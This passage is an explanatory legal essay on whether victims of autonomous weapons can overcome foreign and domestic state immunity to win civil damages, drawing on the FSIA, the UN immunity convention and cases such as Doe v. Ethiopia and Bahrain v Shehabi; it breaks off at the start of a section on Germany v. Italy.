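# Foreign State Immunity and Remedies for Harm Caused by Autonomous Weapons

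## What is foreign state immunity, and how is it used in the argument about autonomous weapons?

Foreign state immunity, also called foreign sovereign immunity or state immunity, is the rule that one country's courts may not hear civil claims against another country unless an exception applies. It comes up regularly in the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics argue that these weapons would open an accountability gap, in which a civilian is killed unlawfully and the law can hold no person or body responsible. They cite immunity from suit as one reason for this gap.

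*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) gives an example in which a mobile land-based system, meant to protect troops, enters a remote village and kills everyone it encounters. Suppose that the system belongs to country A, that the village is in country B, and that a daughter who was away that day wants compensation for her parents' deaths. She could sue A in its own courts, in the courts of B, where the attack happened, or in those of a third country where she now lives. She could instead sue the company that built the weapon or the officer who deployed it. Nearly all of these suits face some rule of immunity, but the rule is not always the same, and writers on autonomous weapons often use one name for all of them.

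### Foreign and domestic immunity

The usual justification for foreign state immunity is that states are equals. A court that judges a foreign government's conduct and orders it to pay is exercising authority over an equal, and states do not consent to such authority merely by existing alongside one another. In *The Schooner Exchange v. M'Faddon* (1812), the US Supreme Court rejected an owner's claim to a ship that the French government had seized and that had docked in Philadelphia for repairs. In 1938, Lord Atkin, a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still held that English courts would not make a foreign sovereign a party to proceedings against its will, whether the claimant sought specific property or damages. Under this doctrine, called absolute immunity, a foreign state is immune almost regardless of what it did.

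Absolute immunity became awkward as governments went into trade, because it covered ordinary commercial disputes, such as a ministry's refusal to pay for cement it had ordered. Many countries therefore moved to restrictive immunity, which protects a state's sovereign acts (*acta jure imperii*), those it does in the exercise of public power, but not its commercial ones (*acta jure gestionis*). The United States codified the restrictive rule in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA). The UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property, which the General Assembly adopted in 2004, would harmonise the rules worldwide, but it had 25 parties in September 2026 and needs 30 to enter into force.

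Restrictive immunity helps unpaid suppliers a great deal but does little for the daughter in the example, because her claim concerns a military attack, which is among the clearest examples of a sovereign act. Country A's purchase of the weapon was presumably commercial, so the manufacturer might be able to sue over an unpaid invoice. Some lawyers think this difference is indefensible and argue that the right to life and the prohibition of torture should take precedence over a rule about which court may hear a case. Defenders of immunity answer that private suits against foreign governments can have serious political and economic consequences for both countries, and that judgments against a foreign state are hard to enforce.

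Domestic sovereign immunity protects a state from suit in its own courts. Unlike foreign state immunity, it is not based on the equality of states, and the state's own legislature can waive it by statute. Foreign state immunity is harder to remove because a legislature that limits it takes a protection away from other countries and has to work within international law, though a foreign state may always consent to being sued. The daughter would face domestic immunity in A's courts and foreign state immunity in the courts of B or a third country, so proving that one route is closed does not prove that the other is.

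### The civil-law chapter of *Mind the Gap*

*Mind the Gap* (2015) makes a detailed and much-discussed argument that civil law offers victims nothing. Human Rights Watch wrote the report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to support a ban on what it calls fully autonomous weapons. The report first argues that criminal law will usually fail, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind, which a machine lacks, and a commander who could neither foresee nor stop the unlawful attack will usually escape liability too. Civil law looks like a natural fallback, since victims bring the suits themselves and may win by proving negligence.

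Human Rights Watch tests the fallback almost entirely against United States law, partly because American companies and the American military are among the leaders in the technology. American courts also have a reputation as the most favorable in the world to injured claimants, so a victim who fails there is unlikely to do better elsewhere. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a reputation for generous tort law is much better evidence of how courts treat companies and motorists than of how far a government can be sued over a war. Countries set different limits on such suits.

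Claimants face practical obstacles before they reach any legal ones. Lawsuits take years and cost money, and a case about a complex weapon needs technical experts as well as lawyers. These burdens deter many claimants who live near the defendant, and they are heavier for a villager on another continent. A charity might pay for the case and find the experts, but the government would probably respond that the technology is a state secret.

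If she sues anyway, the obvious target is the military. It has more money than any soldier, and federal employees are personally immune unless the claim alleges a violation of the US Constitution or is authorised by statute. She might argue that commanders negligently used a weapon prone to unlawful attacks, or used it somewhere it was likely to kill civilians. But the United States is immune from civil suits except where Congress has waived the immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) waives it for many claims for wrongs by federal employees, but with exceptions, three of which Human Rights Watch relies on.

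The discretionary function exception preserves immunity for what agencies do to carry out the government's policy goals. Human Rights Watch thinks it could cover choosing a weapon's design and deciding to use an autonomous weapon in a particular environment, especially because American judges are reluctant to examine military decisions closely. The exception presumably wouldn't cover a technician loading the wrong map into the machine, since that is hard to describe as policy, and government lawyers would look to the other exceptions.

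The combatant activities exception bars claims that arise from the wartime combat activities of the armed forces. American courts apply it to undeclared armed conflicts, and to both the fighting itself and activities connected with it. They used it to reject the claims of families who sued after the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner.

The foreign country exception excludes claims "arising in a foreign country", even when officials planned the operation inside the United States. Human Rights Watch illustrates it with *United States v. Spelar* (1949), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim by the estate of an engineer who died in a take-off crash at an American military airbase in Canada. The crash did not involve combat or a weapon. If country A is the United States, this exception is enough to end the daughter's suit in an American court. Because the exception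 depends on where the claim arose and not on the machine, it would also end her suit if a rifleman or a badly driven army truck had killed her parents.

Human Rights Watch argues that a victim would also struggle to sue the manufacturer, even though a company is not a state. It says American courts often extend the government's protection to its weapons contractors, especially where the military approved the design or the claim arises from combat. Even without that protection, it argues, product liability law would not give the victim an adequate remedy.

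American law recognises two relevant kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own specifications. Courts have usually found such defects in physical things, and Human Rights Watch doubts that they would apply the doctrine to software, where "nothing tangible is manufactured". Claimants also tend to infer the defect from the failure. Brakes that work as designed do not fail, so brakes that failed must have had something wrong with them. The daughter cannot reason that way from her parents' deaths. The laws of war permit an attack on a military target that incidentally kills civilians, provided the harm is proportionate, so a weapon may kill civilians while working as its makers intended. The programmers may also have failed to anticipate the situation. From outside, she could hardly tell whether the deaths resulted from a malfunction, a poor design or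 a lawful strike.

A design defect is a foreseeable and unreasonable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Some courts ask whether the product is as safe as ordinary consumers expect, but American courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. Other courts weigh a product's risks against its benefits. Under that test, the manufacturer of an autonomous weapon can argue that the weapon keeps soldiers out of danger, and early on there would be few comparable weapons to cite as safer alternatives. Claiming that the warnings were inadequate would not help the claimant much either, because everyone knows that weapons are dangerous and the maker of an unpredictable one cannot warn of specific failures. Judges may also think that a sophisticated military buyer that set the specifications should be responsible.

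Rethinking SLIC, a legal blog, describes another difficulty in its post on civil liability for these weapons. A system that learns after delivery may no longer resemble what the company sold, and the law generally does not hold producers liable for later changes they could not foresee.

I find this the part of the civil-law argument in which autonomy does most of the work. 

Combat immunity and the foreign country rule apply to any weapon, but the difficulty of proving a defect comes from software whose behaviour its makers cannot fully predict. Immunity plays no role in this part of the argument.

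Human Rights Watch considers a no-fault scheme that would pay victims on proof of harm alone, but rejects it as a way of closing the gap because it would compensate people without blaming anyone. The chapter concludes on similar grounds that even a successful civil suit could not replace a criminal conviction, because damages would deter less, carry less stigma and give victims less of the justice that comes from punishment. The report recommends a binding international ban on developing, producing and using the weapons, with national laws to match.

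So the case for a ban does not really depend on immunity. If Congress repealed all three exceptions and the daughter collected full damages, Human Rights Watch would still see an accountability gap, because nobody would have been punished. Crootof also starts from the failure of criminal law but draws a different conclusion. She argues that unintended injuries from useful but dangerous machines are "precisely the kind of problem tort law is designed to solve", and proposes making states liable for "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war that give rise to state responsibility. A reader who cares mainly about compensation has reason to side with her, and for that reader it matters a good deal which immunity blocks which suit.

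### How little of the chapter concerns foreign states

*Mind the Gap* discusses immunity almost entirely as it applies to the United States in American courts, meaning domestic sovereign immunity and the contractor defences built on it. The chapter has one general sentence about other governments, stating that sovereign immunity "similarly protects" them in decisions about weaponry, especially in combat abroad. Footnote 69 cites three authorities in support.

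One example in the footnote is *Just v. British Columbia*, a 1989 Canadian case that it describes as finding the Canadian government immune over its policy decisions. Another is section 10 of the United Kingdom's Crown Proceedings Act 1947, which, according to the footnote, makes the government and its soldiers immune for everything that members of the armed forces do on duty. Both concern a government's immunity in its own courts. The description of section 10 is also hard to reconcile with the chapter's next page, where Human Rights Watch reports that the British Supreme Court let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue the government for negligence, while keeping immunity for high-level policy and for decisions in the heat of battle.

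Only the third authority, *Germany v. Italy*, is about foreign state immunity. In that 2012 judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for serious violations of international law. It is a strong authority, but Human Rights Watch gives it only one line. The chapter discusses neither the FSIA nor the UN Convention. It therefore shows fairly well why the daughter would lose against the United States in an American court, but leaves largely open what would happen if she sued at home, or if the weapon were Russian and the victim American.

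Crootof observed in 2016 that writers on autonomous weapons who mention tort law at all concentrate on practical obstacles under domestic law, usually American, and she cited *Mind the Gap* as an example. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, McDougall's 2019 review of the debate, found that most of those worried about the accountability gap think civil suits are no more likely to succeed than prosecutions and are too mild a response to an unlawful killing.

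Human Rights Watch returned to the subject ten years later in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which now treats the accountability gap as a violation of the right to a remedy under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The report covers immunity in less detail than the earlier one. Its section on civil responsibility is about programmers and manufacturers, and it explains how the discretionary function and combatant activities exceptions shield American contractors. It omits the foreign country exception and the earlier report's sentence about other governments. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the two remaining exceptions apply only in the United States, and justifies the focus on the grounds that the country leads in developing the weapons. It also concedes that a civil suit would be more likely than a prosecution to bring redress, though few victims would have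 the money or the access to information that a suit requires.

The policy aim has also shifted, from a ban on fully autonomous weapons to a treaty that would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum called for treaty negotiations to begin in November.

### The fuller argument about foreign states

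Hammond (2015) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Problem of State Accountability* that liability should fall on the state rather than on individual officers or engineers, because the state is best placed to reduce violations by its weapons and seems the most morally culpable actor. But Hammond concludes that the current international regime would need to change, because legal and practical barriers leave it poorly equipped to hold states responsible.

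The Rethinking SLIC post, which draws on Hammond, explains the barriers in more detail. It begins with the law of state responsibility, the international rules under which a state must repair the injury its unlawful acts cause. Those rules generally do not require proof of intent. A state is responsible for war crimes by its soldiers whatever its leaders knew, and the post argues that holding it responsible for its machines would not be a large step. McDougall agrees on this point, finding no convincing argument that autonomy creates any special problem for state responsibility. On this view, country A may well owe reparation for the village, but the daughter has no court that will order A to pay.

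The ICJ hears disputes only between states, and only with their consent, so she cannot bring a case there herself. According to the post, judges in A's own courts are likely to defer to the executive, on the ground that war and foreign relations are its responsibility. *Mind the Gap* reaches much the same conclusion based on the exceptions in the FTCA. The two explanations are compatible, but the obstacles are separate, because judges could still be unwilling to examine a military operation after a legislature repealed a statutory exception.

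According to the post, A would normally have immunity in another country's courts for its sovereign acts, and the exceptions mostly concern commerce. The one that might help the daughter is the territorial tort exception, which allows claims against a foreign state for death, injury or property damage in the country where the claimant sues. The FSIA, the UN Convention and a 1972 European convention all contain a version of it, and most versions do not expressly distinguish sovereign acts from commercial ones. Its wording seems to fit the daughter's case in country B, but the post cites *Germany v. Italy* as an obstacle. In that case, the ICJ held that under customary international law (the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding), the exception does not cover what a foreign state's armed forces do in the country where the case is heard during an armed conflict, even if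 they commit war crimes.

This argument is much better than a general appeal to sovereign immunity because it identifies the court, the exception and why the exception fails. It is also narrower, because the holding, as the post reports it, concerns armed forces in an armed conflict. The holding does not by itself settle the case of a foreign intelligence service that uses an autonomous weapon to kill a dissident in a country at peace.

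## Can a victim sue the foreign state in a United States court?

Suppose the country at peace is the United States. A foreign intelligence service sends a small armed drone to kill an exile in Washington. The drone picks out its target by comparing faces with a set of photographs, and it kills the exile's neighbour by mistake. Whether the neighbour's family can sue the foreign government depends mainly on where the government's agents launched the drone, to some extent on which government it is, and much less on the software's mistake.

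Section 1604 of the FSIA makes foreign states immune from suit in American state and federal courts, and sections 1605 to 1605B contain the main exceptions. If no exception applies, the court has no jurisdiction and the plaintiff loses, however plainly unlawful the attack was. Judges have to check for jurisdiction themselves, so she can lose even if the foreign government ignores the case.

*Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993) rules out the exception for commercial activity. A Saudi government hospital had recruited Scott Nelson, an American, in the United States, and he alleged that Saudi police jailed and tortured him after he reported safety faults at the hospital. The Supreme Court held that his suit was based on the torture, not the recruitment, and that a state's use of its police is a sovereign act even when the police abuse their power. A state's use of military force is also a sovereign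 act, even when abused. A contract to buy the drone wouldn't help the neighbour's family, because their claim would be based on the killing.

### The wrong ship

The closest precedent for an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target at sea involved piloted aircraft. In 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft attacked a neutral oil tanker about 600 nautical miles from Argentina, as it was traveling from the Virgin Islands to Alaska around Cape Horn. The Liberian companies that owned and chartered the tanker sued Argentina in the United States. They argued that American admiralty jurisdiction extends to the high seas, and that the attack had therefore happened "in the United States".

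In *Argentine Republic v. Amerada Hess Shipping Corp.* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected that argument. It held that the FSIA is the only basis for suing a foreign state in an American court, and that its tort exception covers US land and territorial waters but not the open sea. The Court did not need to decide whether the pilots had made a mistake or broken the law of war, so the companies would have lost for the same reason if software had chosen the tanker.

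A US-flagged ship in international waters does not count as part of the United States under the FSIA. In *Schermerhorn v. State of Israel*, passengers on such a ship in the 2010 Gaza flotilla sued Israel for boarding it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears much of this litigation, accepted that older cases treat a ship as part of its flag state's territory, but held that the FSIA uses "United States" in a strictly geographical sense.

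### Killings inside the United States

Section 1605(a)(5), the FSIA's version of the territorial tort exception, applies to harm "occurring in the United States" that a foreign state or its employees on duty wrongfully caused. The classic case is *Letelier v. Republic of Chile* (1980). Chilean agents had built, planted and detonated a car bomb in Washington in 1976, killing Orlando Letelier, an exiled diplomat, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. Chile objected that the alleged acts were governmental. The district court ruled that this exception does not distinguish between sovereign and commercial acts, and let the families' claims go ahead.

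A state can lose its immunity for a political assassination, even though that is a sovereign act. But Congress copied the discretionary function limit into the tort exception from the Federal Tort Claims Act, where it was designed to stop American judges from second-guessing their own government. The *Letelier* court conceded that ordering an assassination involves policy judgment, but held that no state has discretion to order one. Keitner (2025), in *Statutory Copy-Pasting in the Law of Sovereign Immunity*, calls this inquiry "bizarre" and wants Congress to delete the limit. No other country with a tort exception has such a limit.

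The limit for discretionary functions could matter a good deal for autonomous weapons. If other courts follow *Letelier*, it does not cover a decision to murder someone, but a decision to accept a certain error rate, or to field a system after only light testing, looks much more like policy. Keitner mentions a 2024 ruling on a Saudi air force officer who went on a shooting rampage at a naval air station in Pensacola, Florida. The court held that Saudi Arabia was immune for the shooting because it was outside the scope of the officer's employment, and for the claims of negligent supervision because they concerned a discretionary function. A government whose drone accidentally kills someone in Washington might similarly argue that its choice of software was a policy decision, and if that argument succeeded, it would be better protected than a government that had meant to kill.

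### The "entire tort" rule

The bigger obstacle for the neighbour's family is the D.C. Circuit's rule that the "entire tort" must occur in the United States, including the act that precipitated the injury. The court applied this rule to spyware in *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017). An Ethiopian-born American in Maryland, who sued under the name Kidane, opened an infected email attachment. According to his complaint, a program called FinSpy then recorded activity on his computer and communicated with a server in Ethiopia. The court held that Ethiopia was immune because the intent to spy, the programming and the start of the infection all occurred abroad, even though the infection was completed in Maryland when Kidane opened the attachment.

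Each of these points has a parallel in the case of a drone that foreign agents program at home and launch from a ship in international waters. At the oral argument, a judge asked what would happen if Ethiopia mailed a letter bomb to an opponent in America, or hacked a self-driving car and made it crash. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Kidane, Ethiopia's lawyer answered that Ethiopia could not be sued for either.

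The court did not go quite that far. In an earlier case, *Jerez v. Republic of Cuba*, a man said that Cuban jailers had injected him with hepatitis C and that the virus was still injuring him in the United States. The D.C. Circuit rejected his claim, but remarked that a bomb or a package of anthrax sent into the country would be different because the infliction of injury would occur entirely in the United States. Henderson treated the remark as dictum, a comment that does not bind later judges, but did not call it wrong. She also distinguished *Letelier*, reasoning that the agents' conduct in Washington was wrongful without reference to anything done abroad. A later panel considering a deadly physical attack in the United States might find the bomb a better comparison than the spyware.

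In *Olsen v. Government of Mexico* (1984), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed a suit over a Mexican government plane that crossed the border and crashed in California. The court warned that if acts abroad were enough to defeat jurisdiction, foreign states could always point to some. But the plane's pilots made their alleged mistakes in American airspace, whereas a remote drone pilot would be abroad.

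An autonomous drone falls between the two. It selects and attacks its victim after crossing the border, so the family could argue that the act precipitating the death took place in Washington. That argument is stronger than it would be if an officer overseas had triggered the attack. But Kidane lost with a similar argument, in which his lawyers described FinSpy as Ethiopia's "digital agent" at work in his living room. Henderson focused instead on the people who sent the software.

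The statute's text supports critics of the rule. *D.C. Circuit Sets Dangerous Precedent By Immunizing Foreign Governments* (2017), an article by lawyers at the American firm Anderson Kill, points out that the words "occurring in the United States" describe the injury, not the act. The exception also expressly excludes claims for malicious prosecution, which it is hard to imagine a foreign government conducting entirely on American soil. Congress would have had little reason to exclude those claims if the exception never reached conduct abroad. EFF's *Appellant John Doe's Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2017) adds that Congress knew about letter bombs and surveillance drones when it passed the FSIA in 1976, yet did not require a foreign agent to be present.

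EFF, arguing for the losing side, overstated the ruling when it told the full court that Henderson had created a "physical presence" requirement. She relied on the acts that took place abroad, though for a weapon launched from abroad the two readings have much the same effect. Her main defence of the result was that Congress chiefly had traffic accidents in mind. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a victim's family should be worse off after a letter bomb than after a car bomb.

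The criticism has not changed the law. Martin (2021), in *Hacks Dangerous to Human Life*, found that two more circuits had adopted the D.C. Circuit's narrow approach, and Keitner found that courts had used the rule against suits over cyberattacks and China's handling of COVID-19. Levitt and Cervantes (2023), in *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act in the Age of Transnational Surveillance*, concluded that Congress would have to fix the rule.

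Congress created a partial exception in 2016, when it enacted section 1605B as part of the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act. The section removes immunity for physical injury or death in the United States caused by both an act of international terrorism there and a wrongful act of the foreign state, wherever that state acted. It applies to any country, and Martin proposed using it against governments whose cyberattacks kill. But it excludes acts of war, which American terrorism law defines to include acts in the course of an armed conflict between nations, whether or not war has been declared. It also excludes wrongs that amount to "mere negligence". The section could therefore cover a peacetime assassination, but not a missile fired in a war or a border-patrol drone that strayed across the frontier because of a bug.

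### The terrorism exception

For deaths abroad, the only realistic route is section 1605A, the terrorism exception, which dates from 1996. It covers injury or death caused by torture, extrajudicial killing, aircraft sabotage or hostage taking, or by material support for one of these. Judge Millett (2024), in *Borochov v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, sets out the other conditions. The United States must have designated the defendant a state sponsor of terrorism by the time of the act, or later because of it. Either the victim or the claimant must have been an American national, a member of the US armed forces, or a US government employee or contractor doing their job. If the attack happened in the defendant state itself, the claimant must first offer to arbitrate.

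PolicySoup's *S. 706 (119th)*, a page on a 2025 Senate bill, quotes the Congressional Research Service as naming four designated states: Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria. Russia was not on the list, so an American killed in Ukraine by a Russian autonomous weapon would have had no claim under this exception, and neither would one killed by an ally's weapon. The *Schermerhorn* plaintiffs argued that a 2008 amendment had dropped the designation requirement. Their lawyer agreed that this reading would let a foreigner sue Britain in Washington over a killing in Iraq, and the court did not believe that Congress had intended that.

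The most instructive case for weapons is *Hansen v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in June 2024. In January 2020, five days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran fired at least eleven ballistic missiles at al-Asad, an airbase in Iraq that housed American troops. Nobody died, but many people on the base suffered traumatic brain injuries. The injured and their families sued, and Iran did not appear in court.

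They lost because of *Borochov*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided three months earlier. A Hamas attacker had driven a car into a crowd at a Jerusalem bus stop and badly injured several people, but only the attacker died. Millett held that a state cannot have given material support for an extrajudicial killing if no killing took place. The appeal had been about damages for some of the relatives, but the court threw out their claims altogether.

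The *Hansen* plaintiffs made two arguments to get around the ruling. They first argued that Iran had killed Sergeant Jason Quitugua, who was injured in the attack and took his own life 21 months later. The judge, Dabney Friedrich, held that Iran had not intended to drive him to suicide and that his suicide was not the natural result of the attack. The plaintiffs also argued that the missile attack was aircraft sabotage, but Friedrich held that this covers only civil aviation. She acknowledged a "clear gap" in the law, since survivors of torture and hostage taking can sue even if nobody has died. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court CVSGs in Terrorism Case* reads *Borochov* as assuming that the injured could also have sued if a single person had died, which would mean that Iran kept its immunity because everyone at al-Asad survived the missiles.

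*Hansen* does not seem to have led to an appellate ruling. The *Borochov* plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to intervene, but it refused on June 30, 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Borochov v. Islamic Republic of Iran*).

### Can a machine's mistake be a deliberated killing?

Even a death may not be enough, because the FSIA uses the Torture Victim Protection Act's definition of extrajudicial killing, "a deliberated killing not authorized by a previous judgment" of a proper court. The definition excludes killings that international law permits a foreign nation to carry out. Friedrich took "deliberated" to mean intentional or carefully considered, and Millett quoted another court's phrase, "a considered, purposeful act that takes another's life".

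An attack with an imprecise weapon such as artillery can satisfy the test if it was planned, as in *Colvin v. Syrian Arab Republic* (2019). Marie Colvin, an American war reporter, died in 2012 when Syrian artillery hit a makeshift media centre in Homs. The court found that Syrian officials had tracked the journalists there and shelled the building to kill them.

Officials would presumably still have to do the deliberating when a weapon is autonomous, because the exception covers acts by a state's officials, employees and agents. If they sent the weapon to kill one person and it killed another, a court could well call the killing deliberated, much as it would if a hired gunman shot the wrong man. The officials need not have known the victim's name. In *Hansen*, Friedrich inferred from the missiles and a commander's boast about dead Americans that Iran meant to kill or seriously injure people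 at the base.

The case is different if officials sent the weapon to destroy an unmanned radar and it attacked a bus, because they deliberated only about the radar. The families would need to show that the officials knew what was likely to happen. Friedrich cited *Colvin* for the proposition that the consequences must have been "reasonably certain", meaning more likely than not. A court could find that standard met if officials released a weapon into a crowded market, where it was almost certain to kill civilians, but it could hardly do so for a weapon that goes wrong once in a thousand attacks.

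Autonomy might change the result here. A soldier who fires on the bus, believing it to be an army truck, has at least decided to kill the people inside, but when a machine makes the same error, perhaps nobody has made that decision. The judges would probably resolve any doubt in the state's favour, since the D.C. Circuit reads exceptions to immunity narrowly. The families would have one advantage because designated states rarely appear in court, and when they don't, courts accept undisputed factual claims that admissible evidence supports.

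No American court seems to have decided a case about a drone or missile attack under these rules in 2025 or 2026, but new suits could produce a ruling. Briseño (2026) reports in *Iran Sued For Alleged Role In Deadly Jordan Drone Attack* that the families of three American soldiers killed at a base in Jordan sued Iran in January. These families do not face the problem that defeated the *Hansen* plaintiffs. In April 2026 a US-based shipping company sued Iran and several Chinese banks over Houthi missiles that damaged its cargo ship in international waters, according to Skadden's *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act* (2026). The facts resemble those of *Amerada Hess*, except that one of the defendants is a designated state. Section 1605A requires "personal injury or death", so damage to the ship alone would not satisfy it.

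### One strike, four ways

If foreign agents launched the drone in the Washington example from a rented flat across the street, the neighbour's family has a good case under section 1605(a)(5), because the launch, the attack and the death all took place in the United States. If the foreign government argued that its agents never meant to kill the neighbour, the family could cite the case of Ronni Moffitt. Chile's target was Letelier, but the court let the claim by Moffitt's family proceed alongside his.

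If the agents launched the same drone from a ship outside territorial waters, that claim probably fails under *Doe*, at least in the D.C. Circuit. The family would instead argue under section 1605B that a plot to murder an exile is international terrorism. The agents' mistake about the victim shouldn't reduce the killing to mere negligence, since they were trying to kill somebody. But the family would still have to show that the plot was meant to intimidate a population or influence a government, which might not be true of a quiet killing with a private motive.

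If the death had instead occurred in Istanbul and the neighbour were an American, neither section would apply. In the United States, the family could sue the government that sent the drone only if that government were a designated sponsor of terrorism. They could then use the terrorism exception and argue that killing the wrong man was still a deliberated killing. Under *Borochov*, the claim would fail if the drone had only wounded him and killed no one else.

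Finally, suppose that the neighbour in Istanbul and his family were all Turkish. No exception to immunity applies, whichever government sent the drone. The same is true for Crootof's villagers and most of the civilians whom writers on autonomous weapons worry about. The daughter in Crootof's example could sue only if A was a designated state and, when her parents died, she was an American national or a US government employee on duty. Becoming a US citizen afterwards would not allow her to sue.

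### Collecting the money

A family that wins must still collect the judgment, and a foreign state's property has its own immunity from enforcement. In general, a claimant can seize only property that the state uses for commercial activity in the United States, subject to further conditions, and cannot seize military property. The Letelier and Moffitt families won a default judgment and tried to collect it from Chile's national airline, but an appeals court stopped them in 1984. Chile eventually paid under an agreement between the two governments, without admitting liability. Keitner quotes a State Department lawyer, Elizabeth Verville, who told Congress that the FSIA's drafters had probably never expected suits over deliberate wrongdoing by states and that "[g]arden variety negligence was the target."

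Congress has since made it easier to collect from designated states. Victims can claim assets that the US government has frozen, though these seldom cover all the judgments. Gibson Dunn (2025), a law firm, announced that the D.C. Circuit had cleared the way for its clients to claim nearly $10 million in blocked Iranian funds, after two appeals. That is about one per cent of the nearly $1 billion in judgments the clients hold against Iran for its part in the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. A US fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism also pays towards judgments that the states have not paid. In February 2025 Senator Cornyn (2025) and Senator Blumenthal introduced a bill to strengthen the fund.

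Marie Colvin's family won about $302.5 million against Syria, which never appeared in court. The fund does not cover punitive damages, which made up $300 million of the award, so only about $2.5 million could count towards a payment from it. There is no public sign that Syria has paid anything.

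## Can a victim sue where the strike happened, or in a third country?

The daughter in Crootof's example would probably rather sue at home, in country B. The witnesses and whatever remains of the weapon are there, and B's judges have little reason to defer to A's generals. Whether B's courts may hear her claim depends first on B's own law. But international law matters too, because A has a legal complaint against B if B's courts deny an immunity that international law requires.

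The United Nations (2004) convention on state immunity is the nearest thing to a common text. Article 5 gives every state immunity, for itself and its property, in the courts of other states, subject to exceptions in later articles. The convention does not yet have enough parties to enter into force, so it binds no state yet, and once in force it will bind only those that join. The LegaCarta treaty database entry *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property* lists Iran, Iraq and Japan among the states that have joined. Courts in other states still consult the text as evidence of customary law.

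The daughter easily meets the first conditions of the territorial tort exception in Article 12. She wants money for two deaths, and she alleges that they are attributable to A, whose army fielded the weapon. Unlike the American terrorism exception, Article 12 does not require her to show that anyone decided to kill her parents. The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body of lawyers that drafted the article, meant it to cover malicious, negligent and purely accidental harm, whether the state was acting as a sovereign or as a trader. B's court must have jurisdiction under its own rules, and A and B must not have agreed otherwise. States often make such agreements when one stations troops in the other.

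The act must also have occurred at least partly in B. That is easier to satisfy than the American entire tort rule, since planning and programming in A do not weaken her case. But the "author" of the act must also have been in B at the time.

### Who is the author of a machine's attack?

If A's soldiers were in B with the weapon, the author was in B on any interpretation. But an officer might instead launch the weapon from A, leaving it to cross the border, search for an hour and pick out the village by itself.

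On one reading, the author is the person whose conduct caused the deaths, here the officer, who never left A. The ILC's commentary supports this reading, since it refers to the "author or individual" responsible and says that the condition is meant to exclude injuries inflicted across a frontier. A shell fired over the border is an obvious example. If a weapon chooses its target after crossing, a person in A has still sent it into B.

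On the other reading, the author is whatever carries out the act that kills. The weapon both selected and attacked the village while in B. The ILC wanted a close connection between the harm and the country where the victim sues, and a machine that searches for targets over B for an hour has a closer connection to B than a shell does. This reading would also stop a state from escaping suit by sending a machine in place of an agent.

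The first reading is more likely to succeed. Under the second, A could be sued over an autonomous drone but would be immune for a drone that a pilot steered from the same base, and governments are unlikely to have agreed to that. The second reading also treats the machine as the actor, which is an odd position for a claimant whose case is that A acted.

National law can make it easier for victims to sue. Section 5 of the British State Immunity Act 1978 removes immunity for death or injury "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom", and the Act does not require the person who caused the harm to have been in the country. In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court, in *The Kingdom of Bahrain v Shehabi and another* (2026), had to decide what those quoted words mean when no foreign agent has entered the country.

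Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain, allege that Bahrain's agents infected their computers from abroad with FinSpy, the same program as in the American case against Ethiopia. Both say they suffered psychiatric injury when they found out in 2014. Bahrain denies the hacking, but the UK Supreme Court assumed the alleged facts to decide on immunity. It held by three to two that Bahrain is not immune, so the claim can now go to trial (Human Rights First, *UK Supreme Court Clears the Way for Activists to Sue Bahrain*, 2026).

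The UK Supreme Court majority held that a single causative act in the United Kingdom is enough, even if other causative acts took place abroad. They attributed the American entire tort rule partly to wording, since the FSIA refers to "the" tortious act and the British statute to "an" act. They added that an act includes one done by "mechanical, electrical or other automated or remote means". Bahrain had conceded that a state has no immunity when its agents come to Britain and murder someone, as in the polonium poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko. The majority thought it would be arbitrary to grant immunity if an official abroad instead used a drone to plant and detonate a bomb in Britain.

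Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought this confused acts with their effects. In his view, people can act only where they are, so someone who shoots across the Tweed from Scotland and injures a person in England has acted in Scotland. He also found no state practice supporting an exception for agents who stay abroad, and the majority acknowledged that nobody had shown them a decided case. The ruling is therefore strong authority on the British statute but weak evidence of what international law generally allows.

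An autonomous weapon that harms a victim in London now looks like a fairly easy case under section 5, because the majority's definition covers automated means. The same reasoning does not help the daughter with Article 12, because the majority assumed that the author of an act is a human being. It pointed out that the Convention's separate condition about the author would be superfluous if an act always needed a human being on the spot.

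The British statute does not cover anything that foreign armed forces do "while present in the United Kingdom". Judges decide those cases under the older common law, which makes sovereign acts immune. This may produce an odd result in wartime, because a drone unit that never leaves its own country is not obviously present in Britain. On a literal reading, a foreign state would have less protection if its air force struck London from home than if its soldiers opened fire in the street. *Shehabi* did not concern armed forces, and a judge could avoid the anomaly by treating the drone as part of the force. In 2019 an English judge expressly left open whether firing a missile from one country into another is an act in both.

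### *Germany v. Italy*

Most national tort exceptions do not mention war, and neither does Article 12 of the UN Convention. But the ILC's commentary excludes "situations involving armed conflicts", and in 2004 the chairman of the committee that finished the Convention told the General Assembly that it rested on a general understanding that military activities were not covered. No state objected. Norway and Sweden went further when they ratified the Convention, declaring that it does not apply to anything military forces do as part of their official duties, which would include a peacetime raid.

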